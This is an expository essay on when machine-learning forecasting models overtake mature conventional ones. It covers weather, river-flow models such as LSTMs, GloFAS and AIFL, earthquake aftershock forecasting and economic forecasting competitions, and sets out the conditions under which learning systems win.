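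A learned model that improved only because the archive grew would improve more slowly than that. Even under the most generous scaling law that Yu and colleagues fitted, one more year of weather data cuts the error by only 0.6 percent. The fast progress of learned models must therefore have come mostly from other sources, such as better network designs, more computing and new kinds of data. Nobody knows how long those sources will keep producing gains, so a few years of fast progress are a poor basis for predicting progress far into the future.

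### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that learning systems win in the end is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. But as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually do better. Chess, Go and speech recognition all followed this pattern.

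Weather forecasting only partly fits this pattern. Numerical models contain much human knowledge, but they have also used growing computing power very successfully for decades. Sutton's argument is about computing, whereas learned weather models are more likely to run short of observed weather data, which faster computers can't supply. Subramanian and colleagues took the bitter lesson as a reason to use a plain network with few weather-specific features, but their two largest training runs fell short of the predicted gains, probably because they had too little data.

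The main objection is that learning systems still depend on human knowledge, but in a different part of the system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton a week later. He pointed out that the networks that had transformed image recognition depended on a human design, which assumes that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. GraphCast also depends on human choices, such as its evenly spaced mesh and the weight of each variable in training. It learned from ERA5, which would not exist without the physics in ECMWF's numerical model.

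The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply. Sutton's examples don't settle this, because a chess program can make new data by playing itself millions of times, while a weather model can't replay the atmosphere.

### S-curves

In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the consultant Richard Foster made a similar argument about technologies in general. In his view, a technology's performance follows an S-curve as its developers put in more effort, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the technology approaches a physical limit. A new technology starts lower on its own curve and overtakes the old one, often while the old one's makers are still spending money on small improvements.

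Nobody can tell from a flat stretch in performance whether a technology has reached its limit. Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, traced 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically stood still for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies could cross more than once or not at all. The IFS has improved more steadily, but it can still jump, as it did with its 2024 upgrade.

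### One network for 531 rivers

River forecasting is the closest parallel to weather forecasting. Forecasters use the weather over a river's basin, the land that drains into it, to predict how much water will pass a gauge each day. A conventional model calculates how rain and melting snow fill the soil and groundwater and then reach the river. Its constants depend on the basin's soil, rock and plants, so hydrologists usually calibrate them on each river's past flows.

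The usual learned alternative is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which goes through the weather one day at a time and keeps a set of numbers as its memory. Some of these numbers can come to track snow on the ground, even when the training data include no snow measurements.

Hydrologists often score models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always forecasting the river's average flow)

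A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average flow scores 0.

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained one network on nine years of data from 531 rivers in the United States. Its inputs were 270 days of weather and 27 facts about each basin, such as its elevation, soil and forest cover. They tested it on the ten years before the training period and compared it with conventional models that other groups had already calibrated, which avoided the risk of a weak baseline. The table gives the median NSE on the 447 rivers that all the models covered.

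| Model | Calibrated river by river | One calibration for all rivers |
|---|---|---|
| VIC, conventional | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| mHM, conventional | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| HBV, conventional | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LSTM, average of eight networks | Not tested | 0.76 |

An NSE of 0.76 leaves 24 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 32 percent for the best conventional model, so the network's squared error is about a quarter smaller. The conventional models got worse when they had to fit all the rivers at once, because their fixed formulas forced a compromise between rivers. The network could use the differences between basins, and when Kratzert and colleagues left out the 27 facts about the basins, the network's median score over all 531 rivers fell from 0.76 to about 0.65.

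The network's advantage was much smaller for high flows. It underestimated the highest 2 percent of flows by about 16 percent, while HBV and mHM underestimated them by about 19 percent.

### A crossing point in the data

Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, measured how much data a network needs to overtake a conventional model. They trained networks of a similar kind on random sets of the same rivers, with three, six or nine years of data. These are the median scores:

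| Rivers in training | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 26 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 53 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 265 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 531 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The comparison model was mHM, calibrated on nine years of each river's own data. The network, also trained on nine years of data, did worse than mHM when it trained on 13 rivers, about as well with 26 and better with 53. Its gains then shrank, and going from 265 rivers to 531 raised its score by only 0.01.

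Extra years of data seem to have helped more than extra rivers. Nine years from 53 rivers (477 river-years) gave the same score, 0.68, as three years from 531 rivers (1,593 river-years). A three-year record may not include a serious drought or flood. Gauch and colleagues caution that they had few such pairs to compare. Extra data didn't reliably improve scores for the worst-scoring rivers.

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, trained a separate network for each of 531 rivers. The separate networks did worse than one network trained on all the rivers, whereas conventional models show the opposite pattern. The score was still rising when the training set reached all 531 rivers. The researchers also knew of no case in which adding physics to a well-trained river network had made it more accurate.

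The paper gives a simple reason why more rivers help with floods. The network's forecast is a weighted sum of numbers that always lie between −1 and 1, so once training has fixed the weights, there is a highest flow that it can ever forecast:

highest possible forecast = constant + sum of the sizes of all the weights

In the test years, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the limits of the single-river networks. Only 10 were above the limit of the network trained on all the rivers, because the wettest basins had raised its weights. Learned weather models also forecast too few record-breaking values, as if they had a soft limit, but each river network has an exact one.

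Many published tests of learned river models are therefore weak evidence of how good such models can be. Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 used networks trained on single rivers.

### Rivers without gauges

Only a few percent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poor countries have the fewest. Conventional models need local records for calibration, so a network that has learned from other rivers should help most in basins without gauges.

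Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, trained a network on 5,680 gauges and tested it on gauges and years they had left out. They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's conventional model, which ECMWF runs. The network's five-day forecasts of floods that occur every one, two or five years were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because it had been calibrated on some of the test data.

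The network did better than GloFAS at 70 percent of gauges for two-year floods, but at only 49 percent for ten-year floods. Its absolute scores were modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed floods and false alarms lower the score, its average for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the southwest Pacific. Google used the work to build a public forecasting service for more than 80 countries.

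In 2026, Google tested a second version of its flood model, with a new network design and many more rivers in training. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes improved forecasts for rivers with gauges but not for rivers without them. Adding GraphCast's weather forecasts as an input improved both. For rivers without gauges, the median NSE seven days ahead was 0.37 for the first version, 0.37 for the second without GraphCast and 0.48 with it.

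### ECMWF's own river network

ECMWF has run the computing for Europe's flood forecasting systems for more than 15 years and has now built its own learned river model, AIFL. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (*AIFL*, 2026) trained it on 18,588 rivers with reanalysis weather for 1980 to 2019. They then fine-tuned it on the IFS's one-day forecasts for 2016 to 2019 so it would learn to handle the errors in real forecasts.

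The score they used, a version of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, combines timing, average flow and variability, and a perfect model scores 1. AIFL's median for 2021 to 2024 was 0.66. GloFAS's reported score on its own calibrated rivers is 0.70, but those are different rivers and the test used reanalysis weather, so the two figures don't show which model is better. On 1,218 rivers that both covered, Google's first model scored 0.68 and AIFL 0.64. Google had trained its model on less than a third as many river gauges, but the model also received rainfall data from satellites and rain gauges and learned to predict a range of flows.

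AIFL scored 0.663 after training on all 18,588 rivers, slightly better than the 0.645 scored by a version trained only on IFS forecasts for the 2,010 rivers with complete recent records. Fine-tuning and testing used data from about a ninth of the rivers because many gauge records in the collection stop after 2015.

AIFL is also weak on rare floods. Measured against its own flood thresholds, it caught 39 percent of the floods expected every year and a half, 14 percent of five-year floods and no floods expected every ten years or less often. The test was strict, because a forecast one day early or late counted as a miss. ECMWF's blog post *AIFL* (2026) reports no false alarms, but in the paper about 15 percent of the alerts for the smaller floods were false. The model had no false alarms for the rarest floods, probably because it gave no alerts for them.

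### Earthquakes

Earthquake forecasting models have much less data to train on than weather models. A large fault may break only once in a century or more, while detailed instrument records go back only decades. Aftershocks are more common, so researchers have tried learned models on them first.

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network on more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks. Given one place that had aftershocks and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a standard stress formula. A year later, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reported the same score from a formula with two adjustable parameters, compared with more than 13,000 in the network. The data supported a better formula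 than the standard one, but the network's extra parameters did not improve the predictions further.

ETAS, the usual method for forecasting when aftershocks will come, is also simple. It uses a handful of constants to describe how each earthquake raises the chance of others nearby, with larger ones raising it more, and how the effect fades with time. Dascher-Cousineau, Shchur and colleagues (2023), in *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting*, found that a network beat a version of ETAS in southern California once it had more than about 10,000 earthquakes to learn from. But in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), Stockman, Lawson and Werner tested five networks of a related kind on Californian records, and none beat ETAS. With enough data, a network may overtake ETAS on small earthquakes, which are plentiful, but it isn't feasible to collect a record of 10,000 large ones in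 a single region.

### The economy and the M competitions

Economic records are short, and the rules behind them change. Quarterly figures for US output start in 1947, so there are only about 320, and the country had just 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020. People also react to forecasts and policies, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. In 1983, Meese and Rogoff tested the leading economic models of exchange rates, and none reliably beat assuming that the rate would stay the same, which is the economic version of a persistence forecast.

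The M competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982, compare forecasting methods on large sets of real data, mostly business and economic figures. Simple methods did well for decades. One of the best was exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the most weight to the latest.

The fourth competition, in 2018, had 100,000 time series. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than a plain average of three smoothing methods. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10 percent more accurate than that average.

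In the fifth competition, in 2020, by contrast, the best entries relied on machine learning. Teams forecast daily sales of about 3,000 products in ten Walmart stores, and the winner was about 22 percent more accurate than the best simple benchmark. The series were closely related, so one model could learn from all of them how holidays and price cuts affect sales, much as a river-forecasting network learns from many basins. Even so, only about 7.5 percent of the teams beat that benchmark.

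### Conditions for overtaking

A system that learns needs a long and uniform record, but the number of independent examples matters more than the number of years. Nine years of data from 53 rivers were enough for a learned model to beat mHM, while nearly 80 years of economic output contain only 12 recessions. Making a record uniform takes work. Before training AIFL, Taccari and colleagues removed 2,007 duplicate gauges, and when gauges covering nearly the same basin gave conflicting flows, they dropped all of them. Weather forecasters already have a uniform record in ERA5.

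Quick verification matters because it shows developers whether a change worked. A weather forecaster learns within days how good a forecast was, as does a river forecaster if the river has a gauge, but someone who forecasts a large earthquake on a particular fault may never find out. Quick, open tests also expose networks that seem better than they are, as when a model with two parameters performed as well as a network with 13,000.

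The relationships a system learns must also stay roughly the same between the training years and the years being forecast. They do for the atmosphere because the laws of physics don't change, apart from the effects of changing conditions that the model can't see. They are less stable for rivers because people build dams and decide when to release water. Google's second river model improved least on ungauged rivers with many lakes and reservoirs.

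The last condition is that the older method has structural error that a more flexible method can remove. The conventional river models had such error, since their scores dropped when they had to use one calibration for all rivers. In the aftershock study, a two-parameter formula already captured what the data could show, so the network could only match it.

A learning system that meets all four conditions is likely to overtake the mature one, but how long it stays ahead depends on the lowest error it can reach. Subramanian and colleagues' largest training runs levelled off, which suggests that weather models trained on ERA5 alone may be approaching that limit.

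### What the older system keeps

A system that learns often needs data from the older one. All the global river networks described here use ECMWF's weather data. AIFL's median score falls from 0.66 with one-day weather forecasts to 0.22 with ten-day forecasts, which are less accurate.

The people who must act on warnings also trust the older system because they know its faults from years of use. A new model may have faults that nobody has found yet. ECMWF presents AIFL as a possible complement to its physics-based flood systems and says detecting extreme floods is a priority for future work.

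Mature models have a less general advantage on rare events. Numerical weather models still often handle record-breaking weather better than learned models, but conventional river models rely more on calibrated formulas than weather models do. One of them, GloFAS, did worse on average than Google's neural network for every size of flood that Nearing and colleagues tested, up to those expected once every ten years.

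The organization behind the older system can also adopt the new method. ECMWF staff worked on Google's 2024 river study. ECMWF later built AIFL starting from the open-source software that Google's team had used for a public version of its model, and trained it on an open collection of river records that Google researchers had helped create. In weather forecasting, ECMWF also ran outside models such as GraphCast beside its own AIFS. An older organization can therefore keep its position when a learning method overtakes a mature one, particularly if the newcomers publish their tools and the older organization owns the data.
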